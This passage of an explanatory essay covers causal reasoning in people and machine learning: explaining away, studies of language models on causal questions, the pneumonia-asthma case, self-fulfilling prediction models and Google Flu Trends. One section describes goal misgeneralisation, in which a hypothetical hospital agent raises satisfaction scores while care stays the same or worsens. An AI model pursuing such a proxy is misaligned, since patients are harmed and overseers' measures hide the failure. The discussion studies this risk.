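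Both conditions hold for many remedies. Back pain often goes away by itself, and *Illusions of causality* links this to the popularity of alternative medicine for back pain in the United States. A person who takes a remedy every time their back hurts will see many recoveries after taking it and none without it, so their own actions give them no useful comparison.

The experiments may exaggerate the illusion because of how researchers ask the question, according to *Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon* (2023). If the scale runs from "no effect" to "strong effect", a person who is unsure can err in only one direction, so the average rating will be above zero even if nobody is biased. A scale that also lets people answer that the herb does harm avoids this problem. Teaching people about scientific method reduces the illusion somewhat, as the title of the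 2024 study indicates.

### Base rates without a cause

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, the psychologists who founded the modern study of biases in judgement, found that people's use of a statistic depends on whether they can give it a causal meaning. In their best-known example, a cab hits someone at night. In the city, 85% of cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness says the cab was Blue, and tests show that the witness identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time. The probability that it was Blue is

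(0.15 × 0.8) / (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2) ≈ 0.41.

Most people answer 80%, ignoring the base rate, which is the share of cabs of each colour.

In another version, the two companies have the same number of cabs, but Green cabs are involved in 85% of accidents. The calculation is the same, but now people use the base rate, and their typical answer drops to about 60%. The accident figures suggest that Green's drivers are reckless, which would help to cause an accident. The number of cabs each company had in the earlier version is just as informative, but it doesn't suggest a cause.

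Krynski and Tenenbaum found in 2007 that supplying a cause can help people solve other problems of this kind. In a standard question about breast cancer screening, people learn what share of healthy women test positive but not why. More people reached the right answer when they also learned that harmless cysts caused these false positives. This suggests that people had trouble fitting an unexplained percentage into a causal model, and weren't simply bad at arithmetic.

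### Explaining away

Suppose a lawn is wet after any night when it rains or the sprinkler runs, and dry otherwise. It rains on half of all nights, and the sprinkler independently runs on half. The four combinations of rain and sprinkler are then equally likely, so the probability of rain is the fraction of the combinations fitting the evidence in which it rains.

| Evidence | Combinations that fit | Combinations with rain | Probability of rain |
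|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Wet lawn | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Wet lawn, sprinkler ran | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Wet lawn, sprinkler did not run | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The wet lawn raises the probability of rain from 1/2 to 2/3. Learning that the sprinkler ran lowers it back to 1/2, because the sprinkler fully accounts for the wet lawn. Rain and the sprinkler are independent overall and become connected only once we know the lawn is wet.

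Explaining away depends on how the causes combine. If a fire needs both a spark and oxygen, a fire shows that both were present, and learning about the spark does not make oxygen less likely. Weak causes also explain away less than strong ones.

*Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence* (Cruz, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) summarizes earlier work as showing that people do explain away, but less than the causal structure requires. This may be because most experiments only describe the causes in words, without giving their strength. In *Do Markov Violations and Failures of Explaining Away Persist with Experience?*, Rottman and Hastie (2015) therefore let people learn the strengths from examples. They showed 51 students 32 cases each, in which two bodily chemicals, X and Z, sometimes raised a third, Y. Each cause was present in half the cases and, when present, raised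 Y half the time. The students then estimated how many people out of 20 would have a high level of X, and earned 8 cents for each correct answer.

| Evidence | Correct probability of X | Average judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Y is high | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Y is high, Z is high | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Y is high, Z is low | 1.00 | 0.69 |

People raised their estimate when they learned that the other cause was present, though they should have lowered it. They should have been certain of X once they learned that the other cause was absent, but their average answer was no higher than when it was present.

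The students might reasonably have distrusted such a small sample, since only four of the 32 cases had Y high and Z low. Laplace's rule, a standard correction for small samples, adds one imaginary case of each kind to the count. This changes the three correct answers to 0.69, 0.58 and 0.83. Caution about the sample therefore explains only part of the gap in the last row, and it cannot explain why the estimates moved the wrong way in the second row.

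### Letting irrelevant facts matter

The same students also used information they should have ignored. In a chain where X causes Y and Y causes Z, anyone who knows Y learns nothing more about X from Z. This is an example of the Markov condition, which states that once we know a variable's direct causes, only its own effects can tell us more about it. When Y was high, the correct probability of X was 0.75 regardless of Z, but the students' average answer was 0.78 if Z was also high and 0.59 if Z was low. They made a smaller error of the same kind when Y was a common cause of X and Z. Of the 51 students, 44 shifted their answers in the direction of the irrelevant variable.

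*Failures of explaining away and screening off* (Rehder and Waldmann, 2017) attributes both mistakes to an associative bias, the "rich-get-richer" principle. When some of the variables in a causal story are present, people think the others probably are too. This raises their estimate for a second cause when explaining away should lower it. Rehder and Waldmann found larger errors when they described the causal relations in words than when people saw data. Rottman and Hastie's results agree in one respect. After seeing the data, their students correctly treated the two causes of Y as independent when they did not know Y, giving 0.52 and 0.51 where the answer was 0.5.

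*A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning* (2025) discusses the mutation sampler, a theory of how the bias arises. In this theory, people imagine a typical case, with every variable present or every variable absent, then change one variable at a time and keep a rough count of the cases they have imagined. The count would give the right probabilities if people had unlimited time, but in only a few steps they don't get far from the typical cases, in which everything goes together. People's answers also tend to be too near the middle of the scale, an error that *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure* (2024) lists alongside the other two.

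Some of these errors may come from background knowledge. A statement that X causes Y and Y causes Z does not rule out a separate route from X to Z, and real chains often have one. But Rottman and Hastie told their students that no other variables mattered, and showed them cases with no sign of another route.

### Language models on the same questions

Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, gave language models eleven questions that Rehder and Waldmann had put to 48 students. The questions were set in stories about sociology, economics and weather, each with two independent causes of one effect. In one story, high urbanisation and low interest in religion each cause high social mobility. The models had to estimate, from 0 to 100, how likely a variable was to have a particular value, given information about the others.

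The questions do not give the strength of each cause, so they have no single correct answer. The researchers instead fitted a causal model to each set of answers by adjusting the strengths, and measured how closely it matched them. A good fit means the answers are consistent with one another under some causal model.

| | Correlation with people's answers | Correlation with the fitted causal model | Average gap from the fitted model, in points |
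|---|---|---|---|
| Students | – | 0.77 | 11.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.88 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.66 | 0.88 | 9.9 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.68 | 0.83 | 11.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 15.4 |

Three of the models were thus more consistent than the students. They also treated the two causes as independent. The students wrongly treated them as related, and GPT-3.5 made this error more strongly. Dettki and colleagues fitted the mutation sampler and estimated that the students took about four steps. They estimated between 26 and 44 steps for the three better models, too many for the starting point to matter much.

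None of the models explained away fully. Gemini lowered its estimate for one cause when told that the other was present, but hardly raised it when told that the other was absent. GPT-4o and Claude raised their estimates a lot when told that the other cause was absent, but when told that it was present, GPT-4o lowered its estimate only slightly and Claude raised its estimate. The comparison in the table somewhat favours the models. The students answered with a slider that started at 50, which may have drawn their answers to the middle, and the models ran at a setting that removes most random variation.

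Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, extended the comparison to more than 20 models, with the same 48 students as the human baseline. They measured explaining away as

P(cause | effect, other cause absent) − P(cause | effect, other cause present),

which is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5 for the lawn. The students' figure was about 0.1. Most models scored much higher, and most also kept the two causes independent, though a minority shared the human bias. Adding irrelevant text to the questions weakened explaining away in many models and made them connect the two causes more often. Asking them to reason step by step largely restored explaining away.

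The new study also measured how far people and models allowed for causes that the story left out. It used the formula

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)^C₁ (1 − m₂)^C₂,

where C₁ and C₂ are 1 if the cause is present and 0 if not, m₁ and m₂ are the strengths of the causes, and b is the probability that the effect occurs without either. For the lawn, both strengths are 1 and b is 0. Most models answered almost as if the stated causes were the whole story, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so nearly completely. The students allowed more for other influences.

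Allowing for other causes is often sensible, and it makes weak explaining away partly reasonable. If a neighbour's hose also wets the lawn on half of the nights when it would otherwise stay dry, the figure for explaining away falls from 0.5 to about 0.17. However, the average strengths that the 2025 study fitted to the students' answers imply a figure of roughly 0.18, well above the 0.1 that the students showed. Allowing for other causes also does not explain why they treated the two independent causes as connected.

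Dettki and colleagues accept that their instructions did not specify whether to consider unmentioned causes, so people and models may have answered slightly different questions. They also tested only one causal structure and had no human answers to the questions with irrelevant text. Within those limits, the better models came closer to the formal standard than people did, and they had not simply copied human biases from human writing.

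### Are simple rules a weakness?

Tversky and Kahneman held that people judge probabilities with heuristics that are generally useful but produce predictable errors. For example, people judge how likely something is by how well it fits a typical case, and so neglect base rates. The remedy in this tradition is to correct or replace people's judgements. Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, quote Kahneman's 2018 advice: "You should replace humans by algorithms whenever possible."

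The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that heuristics often do better than more complicated methods because they ignore information. His best-known rule, take-the-best, can be used to guess which of two cities is larger. It goes through cues, such as whether a city has a football team in the top division, in order of reliability, and uses only the first one on which the cities differ. In 1999, Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared this rule with multiple regression, which weighs all the cues, on 20 real data sets. Regression was more accurate on the data used for fitting (77% against 75%), but take-the-best was more accurate on new cases (71% against 68%).

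The explanation is statistical. A method's expected squared error on new cases is

bias² + variance + noise,

where bias is the error it would make on average over many samples, and variance is how much its predictions change from one sample to another. A crude rule with a bias of 2 and a variance of 1 contributes 4 + 1 = 5. A flexible method with no bias and a variance of 9 contributes 9. Larger samples reduce the variance, so the flexible method eventually wins in a stable world. If conditions keep changing, old data are a poor guide and there may never be enough new data. Gigerenzer expects simple rules to do best under these conditions, and has applied the idea to influenza forecasts.

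A heuristic like take-the-best doesn't need a causal model. Having a football team is a sign that a city is large but doesn't make it large, so the heuristic can rely on a shortcut just as a network can. It may cope better with change because it has fewer things to get wrong, but it will fail badly if the change affects the one cue it uses.

Gigerenzer also questions whether some biases are as serious as they look. In 1995 he and Ulrich Hoffrage gave people base-rate problems as counts instead of percentages. In the cab problem, the witness would call 12 of the 15 Blue cabs and 17 of the 85 Green cabs Blue, so 12 of the 29 cabs called Blue really are Blue. The share of correct answers across their problems rose from 16% to 46%. Kahneman and Tversky replied that many errors persist when people work with counts.

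Rottman and Hastie's experiment supports that reply for judgements about causes. Their students learned from individual cases and answered in numbers of people out of 20, which is close to the format Gigerenzer recommends, and they still failed to explain away. But the experiment had fixed probabilities and no hidden influences. In ordinary life, things that go together often share an unmentioned cause, so expecting them to go together may be right more often than treating them as independent. The two traditions partly disagree about which situation better tests human judgement, and laboratory results alone cannot settle that.

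### Theories ahead of the data

Felin and Holweg, who study strategy and management, reject the assumption behind Kahneman's advice, which is that people and computers both process information and differ only in computing power. They argue that people start from a theory about what causes what, and use it to decide which data to look for and which experiments to run. A theory can therefore justify a belief that the existing evidence does not support. They call this a data-belief asymmetry, and argue that the beliefs of AI systems, by contrast, can only reflect past data.

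Felin and Holweg's main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte pointed out that no bird heavier than about 50 pounds could fly, and concluded that a flying machine was impossible. Lord Kelvin agreed. The German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal died in a crash in 1896, and Samuel Langley's machine failed in public nine weeks before the Wright brothers flew in 1903. Felin and Holweg conclude that anyone who had matched their beliefs to this evidence would have given up on powered flight. The Wrights worked from a theory of what flight required, and tested wings and gliders to produce new data.

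The example shows the difference between a correlation and a causal model. LeConte had found a pattern in birds, but it need not hold for a machine with an engine and fixed wings. The example is weaker evidence that people should believe things ahead of the data. Felin and Holweg admit that they selected the case "opportunistically". Inventors of perpetual motion machines also had theories and ignored the evidence, and a fair test would have to count them as well as the Wrights. The Wrights also had supporting evidence, since birds fly despite being heavier than air, and the brothers had studied the records of Lilienthal's many successful glides.

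The same disposition sustains illusions of causality, because a patient with a firm theory about a herb will keep taking it and never see what happens without it. A theory leads to new knowledge only if the person who holds it runs tests that could prove it wrong. It isn't clear that only people have this ability. The network that Lampinen and colleagues trained on recordings discovered a causal link that none of the recordings contained, although Felin and Holweg write that a language model does not reason and cannot solve new problems.

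## Which tasks would such a system get wrong that people get right?

A network with a poor causal model still gets many tasks right. To predict whether it will fail at a task, it helps to know whether the task is to predict what will happen or to decide what to do, whether the conditions match those in training, whether the record includes the confounder, and whether the system sees the results of its actions.

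### Deriving the prediction

With a long enough record, a system can forecast Y by estimating P(Y | X), the probability of Y when X is observed. Choosing whether to change X requires P(Y | do(X)), the probability of Y when someone sets X, which the record generally does not determine.

Forecasts can also fail under new conditions, which decisions often create. Once the shop gives out shorts, people wear them on cloudy days, which was rare in the past data.

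If the record includes the weather, a seller can compare predictions for days with the same weather, but someone still has to know to hold the weather fixed. Feedback can make up for missing weather data if the seller gives out shorts on randomly chosen days.

Errors should therefore be most common when the system has to choose an action under new conditions, with a hidden confounder and no feedback. A forecast under familiar conditions is safe from these errors, even if a confounder is hidden and there is no feedback.

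People will do better on the dangerous tasks only if they know something the record lacks. This is usually a mechanism, such as how the weather affects both clothing and appetite. If nobody knows the mechanism, or people believe in a false one, they have no advantage.

People should do worse than a network when they have to weigh many weak cues under stable conditions. Suppose a yes-or-no question comes with 25 independent cues, each pointing to the right answer 60% of the time. Someone who goes with the majority of three cues is right about 65% of the time, and someone who goes with the majority of all 25 is right about 85% of the time, even if none of the cues is a cause of the outcome. A network can learn how much weight to give each cue, while a person will probably attend to only a few and may see effects that are not there.

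The table applies this reasoning to eight tasks. Its last column is a prediction, not a measurement.

| Task | Forecast or action | Conditions | Confounder | Feedback | Who should do better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast tomorrow's ice-cream sales in the same town | Forecast | Same | Irrelevant | Daily | Network |
| Estimate from 200 facts whether a borrower will repay | Forecast | Stable | Irrelevant | Slow | Network |
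| Judge a useless herb from the records of a randomised trial | Action | Same | Removed by chance | In the record | Network |
| Play a familiar video game after long practice | Action | Same | On the screen | Immediate | Network |
| Estimate flu cases in a new kind of epidemic | Forecast | New | Hidden | Weekly | Person with a simple rule |
| Decide whether to give away shorts | Action | Changed by the action | Hidden | None | Person |
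| Drive a car after learning only from recordings | Action | Changed by the action | Partly in view | None in training | Person |
| Decide which pneumonia patients can go home | Action | Changed by the action | Care is unrecorded | Late | Person |

There is some evidence that stability matters. *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) cites a comparison of economists' forecasts with simple rules. The economists did better on steady quantities such as government spending, the simple rules did better on volatile ones such as interest rates, and they did about equally well on economic growth. The economists were not using deep networks, so the comparison supports the general principle more than the predictions in the table.

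### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known real case, a large project from the mid-1990s that used machine learning to estimate each pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The plan was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others at home. One of the programs, which produced rules that people could read, learned a rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk.

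Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care.

Some invented figures show how a correct forecast could then kill people. Suppose patients with asthma have a 20% risk of death if they stay at home, and patients without it have a 10% risk. The hospital puts everyone with asthma into intensive care, which cuts their risk to 5%, and treats everyone else at home. A network trained on the records learns

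P(death | asthma) = 0.05 and P(death | no asthma) = 0.10.

Both forecasts are exactly right. Now the hospital adopts the network and sends home anyone with a forecast below 8%. This policy sends home precisely the patients with asthma. Their risk returns to

P(death | asthma, do(home)) = 0.20,

so 20 in every 100 die instead of 5.

The network did not even get the effect of asthma wrong. Under the hospital's old practice, having asthma really did lower a patient's risk, because it got them into intensive care. The mistake was to use that figure for a decision that took the intensive care away. The variable missing from the forecast is the treatment, which is a step between asthma and survival, not a common cause of both. (Asthma is a confounder for a different question, the effect of intensive care, because it influences both who receives the care and who would die without it.)

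Adding the treatment to the record would not solve the problem in this example. No patient with asthma stayed at home, so a network could not learn the 20% from the data. If one in twenty had stayed at home by chance, a network without the treatment column would forecast 5.75%, which is still far too low. With that column, it could learn both the 5% and the 20%, given enough patients.

The most accurate models in the project were neural networks. On one data set they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weighted score for each patient. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. The team still decided not to use the networks on patients. It assumed that they had also learned the asthma pattern, which it knew several ways to correct, but it worried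 about similar patterns that nobody had spotted. Pregnant women, for example, might also receive especially vigorous treatment and so appear to be low-risk.

The team chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned to associate asthma with lower risk, but anyone could see the weight on asthma and change it. When Caruana and colleagues later trained a newer kind of readable model on 14,199 patients from the project, the pattern reappeared. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, and the researchers suspect the same explanation.

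People caught the error because they knew something about asthma. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an account of the same project, says that nobody needs a medical background to question the rule. The team asked the doctors about it, and they thought the pattern was probably real and suggested that intensive care explained it. A doctor who followed the crude heuristic "asthma makes pneumonia dangerous, so admit the patient" would predict deaths less accurately than the network but make better decisions.

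The doctors could use their knowledge to object only because one program produced its rule in words. They could not have questioned a pattern spread over the weights of a neural network. Their explanation is convincing, but nobody tested it by randomly choosing patients with asthma to send home, which would have been unethical.

### Harmful forecasts that seem to come true

In the pneumonia example, the extra deaths would eventually contradict the forecast of 5%. But some harmful models look better after a hospital starts to act on them. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that wants to spare more dying cancer patients the side effects of radiotherapy, so it gives the treatment only to those whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst outlook,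 so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones do.

With some invented figures, the chances of surviving for six months might be:

| Tumour | With radiotherapy | Without radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60% | 60% |
| Fast-growing | 40% | 20% |

The hospital used to give everyone radiotherapy, so the model forecasts 60% survival for patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% for the others. Under the new policy, only patients with slow-growing tumours receive radiotherapy. It doesn't affect their survival, which stays at 60%, but survival among the others drops to 20%. If the two groups are the same size, overall survival falls from 50% to 40%. The model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, so anyone relying on AUC would think the policy had worked.

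Conversely, a helpful model can score worse once doctors act on it. Suppose a model divides people into two equal groups, one with a 30% risk of a heart attack and the other with a 10% risk, and doctors give the high-risk group a drug that cuts its risk to 10%. The model's AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.50, no better than chance, because the treatment it prompted has removed the difference in risk between the groups.

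Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out when each of these outcomes occurs, assuming that the model uses one yes-or-no feature and that doctors previously treated everyone or nobody. In that setting, one can tell harm from benefit using the change in AUC, but only if one also knows the old treatment policy and whether the predicted outcome is good or bad. Their simulations produced harmful self-fulfilling forecasts with quite ordinary treatment effects, though real hospitals have more complicated treatment policies than the proof assumes.

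A model is calibrated if, for example, 40% of the patients to whom it gives a 40% chance of survival do survive. They also prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start to use it, then its use has changed nobody's treatment, or has changed it only where treatment makes no difference. Such a model is useless for choosing treatments. Poor calibration after doctors start to use a model shows that something has changed, but not whether the change was harmful. In the radiotherapy example, the forecast of 40% would no longer match the 20% who survive, but the forecast of a 30% heart-attack risk would also be wrong after the drug had worked.

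So feedback does not always remove errors. A system can receive the result of every decision and still not learn whether the decision was right, because it has no record of what another decision would have done. Testing at another hospital exposed the shortcuts in the X-ray studies, but it would not help here if that hospital treats its patients in the same way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that gives the model to some doctors, chosen at random, and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the other doctors' patients.

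People can trap themselves in the same way. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, in which a machine oxygenates the blood outside the body, only to patients whom a model gives at least a 10% chance of survival. The model puts certain transplant patients below 10%, so they stop receiving ECMO and more of them die. Nobody then notices when the technology improves enough to save them. A doctor who considered these patients hopeless and withheld ECMO would produce the same record without a model. People have an advantage here only if someone doubts the forecast and tries the treatment.

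### Google Flu Trends and last week's count

Estimating this week's flu cases is a forecasting task, so the main danger is a change in conditions. Google's engineers chose 45 of 50 million search queries and combined them to estimate the share of doctor visits in the United States that were for flu. On data from 2007 and 2008, the estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with the official figures. In 2009 the system failed to predict the swine flu outbreak, which did not follow the usual winter pattern. Google increased the number of queries to about 160, but from August 2011 to September 2013 the new version's estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. Google closed the service in 2015.

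Katsikopoulos and colleagues compared Google Flu Trends with a simple rule, which predicts that this week's share of visits that were for flu will equal the latest official figure, from the week before. Over more than eight years, the rule was wrong by an average of 0.20 percentage points, and Google Flu Trends by 0.38. Health officials later revise their figures, so a forecaster at the time would have had slightly worse data. With the figures as first published, the average errors were 0.27 for the rule and 0.42 for Google Flu Trends.

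One suggested reason for the errors of Google Flu Trends is causal. People search for flu symptoms because they are ill, but also because they have read about flu in the news, so in a week of heavy coverage the same number of searches means fewer sick people. A system that has learned only how searches and doctor visits usually go together cannot allow for this. Searches prompted by the news do not affect the official count.

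The comparison is limited evidence about human judgement, because no human forecasters took part. The researchers picked the rule because psychologists have found that people rely on recent events when things are changing. The rule also has no causal model. It works because flu usually changes slowly from week to week, and if cases doubled every week, it would always give half the true figure.

Simplicity is not the whole explanation either. Castle, in *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*, objects that Katsikopoulos and colleagues confuse simplicity with adaptability. Their results support her. A rule that used the figure from a year earlier was just as simple, but its average error was 0.73 percentage points, much larger than Google's. A regression that used the latest count and was updated weekly did about as well as the simple rule. The successful methods all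 used the latest official count.

A rule that managers used in practice provides better evidence about people. Managers at an airline and a clothing firm treated customers as lost if they had bought nothing for nine months. Katsikopoulos and colleagues report that this rule misclassified 23% of the airline's customers, compared with 27% for a standard statistical model, and 17% of the clothing firm's, compared with 25%. At an online music shop, the two methods did equally well.

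### What these older models can show

None of these systems was a deep network. Google Flu Trends added up weighted search variables, and the pneumonia project used rules, logistic regression and the neural networks of the 1990s. These systems therefore cannot show how often deep networks make such mistakes.

The pneumonia case can show where the mistakes come from. Three quite different methods learned that asthma lowers risk, because that best described the data. A deep network trained to predict deaths from the same records would probably learn it too, and greater accuracy would only bring its forecast closer to the misleading 5%. Richens and Everitt's theorems imply that a system with a wrong causal model must do badly under some change of conditions, and here acting on the forecast causes that change.

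A language model differs because it was trained on text that describes asthma as dangerous. If someone showed it the rule, it would probably object, as the doctors did. It might not object if a manager asked it to turn the risk scores into a discharge policy, since Okumura found that models often stop being cautious about causation when they give practical advice.

### Where people expect a language model to succeed

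Uneven errors do less damage if people know where to expect them. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) examines how people form these expectations. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, on questions from 79 kinds of task.

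Most randomly chosen pairs of questions did not change anyone's estimates. When people did generalise, they did so consistently enough that a small language model could learn to predict which pairs would change their estimates. Wrong answers tended to affect people's estimates more than right ones did.

People often misjudged what a model could do from the answers they had seen it give. After seeing Llama-2, an open model from 2023, correctly calculate a figure in economics, participants became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it then got a sum wrong. It also kept track of players swapping positions in one football question but failed on another with nearly the same wording.

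The researchers then compared eight models, using a score that is higher when people are confident about the questions a model gets right and doubtful about the ones it gets wrong. For a user who relies on a model when it seems more than 50% likely to be right, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569. For a user who requires 99% confidence, mistakes count 99 times as much as correct answers, and GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379. The score at that setting depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the questions the model gets wrong, so 0.379 means that, on average, they gave GPT-4 a better than 60% chance of answering those questions correctly.

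The reversal is small. A much weaker model did best at the 99% setting, scoring 0.392. The researchers estimated these scores from 500 pairs of questions and used the small model's predictions of people's beliefs, so the gap of 0.013 may be partly chance. The finding that people were overconfident about every model's mistakes is more reliable.

A better model can do worse in practice if people misjudge what it can do. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and its owner realises this and gives it only arithmetic problems. It gets them all right. A second model can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not elementary calculus. Its owner reasonably assumes that a model that can do advanced calculus can also do elementary calculus, and gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of problem. The second model gets a third of its problems wrong, even though it can do everything the first can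 and more.

That assumption would be sound for a human student, which suggests that people misjudge language models because they expect human patterns of error. Vafa and colleagues compare the process to judging another person's expertise, but they did not test whether people were using human errors as their guide. The models they studied are also old now, and users have had time to learn.

If the explanation is right, it applies especially to causal tasks. Someone who can explain clearly why correlation is not causation will usually remember it when advising a shop. A manager who hears a language model explain this point may therefore trust the model's advice on the decisions where it is least reliable.

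### Is this a problem of competence or of goals?

In 2022, researchers concerned mainly about AI safety argued that scaling might have a built-in flaw. They distinguished three things that people hope to get from scaling: systems that are highly competent, that understand human concepts, and that reason with those concepts. They thought causal confusion was likely to prevent such reasoning, somewhat less likely to prevent understanding, and least likely to prevent competence.

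They worried that a system might be confused about something connected with its goal, and then pursue the wrong thing skilfully. Suppose a developer trains an agent to improve hospital care, using records in which well-treated patients also gave high satisfaction scores. The agent may learn to aim at the scores, and could then raise them very effectively with better food and cheerful staff while treatment stayed the same or got worse. Safety researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent is competent, but it doesn't reason with its developer's concept of "good care".

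Critics replied that this is mainly a problem of capability. They argued that a system that misunderstands what causes what will fail at ordinary tasks, which gives developers a strong commercial reason to fix it, and that a superintelligent system was unlikely to be confused about basic causes. One critic added that people also misjudge the effects of their actions, as they did when they put lead in petrol. The researchers largely accepted the point about superintelligence, but said their argument was about whether scaling alone would produce such a system. They also suggested that many powerful abilities might not require a sound causal model, in which case developers could make great progress without fixing the problem.

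The critics are right that ordinary commercial pressure should deal with errors that show up in whatever the system's owner measures. The ice-cream seller, for example, loses money on free shorts and soon wants a better system. But the hospital agent's owner checks satisfaction scores, which keep going up, so commercial pressure would favour the agent despite its errors. The radiotherapy example has the same problem, although it involves no goals, only a forecast and a measure that improves as patients die. The safety concern is strongest for errors that don't show up in the owner's measures, in systems that are competent enough for people to rely on but not yet good enough to avoid the confusion.

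### Other reasons for uneven errors

A system may fail at tasks that people find easy for reasons that have nothing to do with causes.

A system may fail because it has too little data. A network that has seen only three photographs of cows on beaches may fail on the fourth for that reason alone. A system may also fail because the task is long. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot correct itself, it will complete a 100-step task only about 37% of the time. Or it may perceive the situation badly, like the game-playing networks that performed worse when the software shrank their images in a slightly different way.

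*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys other explanations for language models' reasoning failures, including limited working memory, attention that spreads too widely in complex tasks, training that rewards likely words over careful reasoning, and biases copied from human writing. Some researchers also blame the models' learning from text without acting in the world, which is close to the explanation that they are weak at causal modelling.

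Some of these weaknesses could easily be mistaken for a weakness in causal modelling. Song and colleagues report that earlier information in a prompt interferes with recall of later updates much more in models than in people. A question about an intervention often states one value for a variable and then asks what would happen if someone changed it. A model that keeps using the old value will give a wrong answer even if it represents the causal structure correctly.

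The explanations differ in what should reduce the errors:

| Explanation | What should reduce the errors | Where the errors should appear |
|---|---|---|
| Poor causal model | Experiments, or knowledge of the mechanism | Decisions, and forecasts under new conditions |
| Thin data | More examples of the same kind | Rare cases, including simple forecasts |
| Long tasks | Shorter tasks, or checks along the way | Late in a task, whatever it is about |
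| Poor perception | An accurate description in words | Images and sensor readings |

The pneumonia case fits only the causal explanation. Thousands more patients would have confirmed the asthma pattern, the task had one step, and there was nothing wrong with the records. The cause of Google Flu Trends' failure is less clear. Its designers compared 50 million queries with only a few winters of flu data, so some of the queries they chose probably matched by accident. This shortage of data could explain part of the failure, even without the effect of news coverage. Llama-2's error in the second football question does not look causal, since the model had just solved the same kind of problem.

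### A test that changes only the mechanism

To separate these explanations, a researcher could change what causes what and leave everything else as it was. For a language model, this might take the form of two short stories about an ice-cream shop:

- Each morning a coin decided whether the shop played music, and the weather decided who kept the log.
- Each morning the weather decided whether the shop played music, and a coin decided who kept the log.

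In both stories, 83% of visitors bought an ice cream on days with music, and 37% did on days without it. These figures show that music increases sales if the coin toss determined which days had music and there were enough days, but not if the weather did, because sunshine could then account for the whole difference.

The two stories contain exactly the same words and numbers, so they are equally long and familiar, and a program that only counted words could not tell them apart. The researcher would give credit only when a solver got both right. A solver that always answered yes would get half of single questions right but none of the pairs, and one that guessed at random would get a quarter of the pairs. The researcher should also vary the order of the clauses, or a model could learn to answer by checking whether the coin comes first.

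The test needs a control that changes the story's surface details but not its mechanism. For example, the shop could become a kiosk and the music coloured lights, while the coin still chooses the days. A good solver would change its answer whenever the mechanism changed and never when only the surface details did. A solver that changed its answer equally often in both cases would be unstable in general, and one that hardly ever changed it would be ignoring the mechanism. Asking afterwards what the coin decided would catch solvers that had simply misread the story.

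The same idea works for a driving network. In the earlier example, the dashboard light came on when the driver braked, for three seconds in every minute. In a simulator, the researcher could disconnect this light from the brake and turn it on at random, still for three seconds a minute. As a control, the researcher could do the same to a light that normally shows when the heater is running. Both changes produce some unfamiliar pictures, and neither makes the road harder to see or the journey longer. If the network drove worse only after the change to the brake light, its braking must have depended on that light.

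Researchers should also give the stories to people. Most should pass, because people usually reason correctly about interventions when they know who or what made the choice. They may do worse if the story about music is convincing, since a plausible mechanism can lead people to overlook how someone collected the data. A network trained only on the shop's log should fail, because the log looks the same in both stories. There is no firm prediction for how a language model would answer the four questions, because the sentence about the coin includes the information missing from the log.
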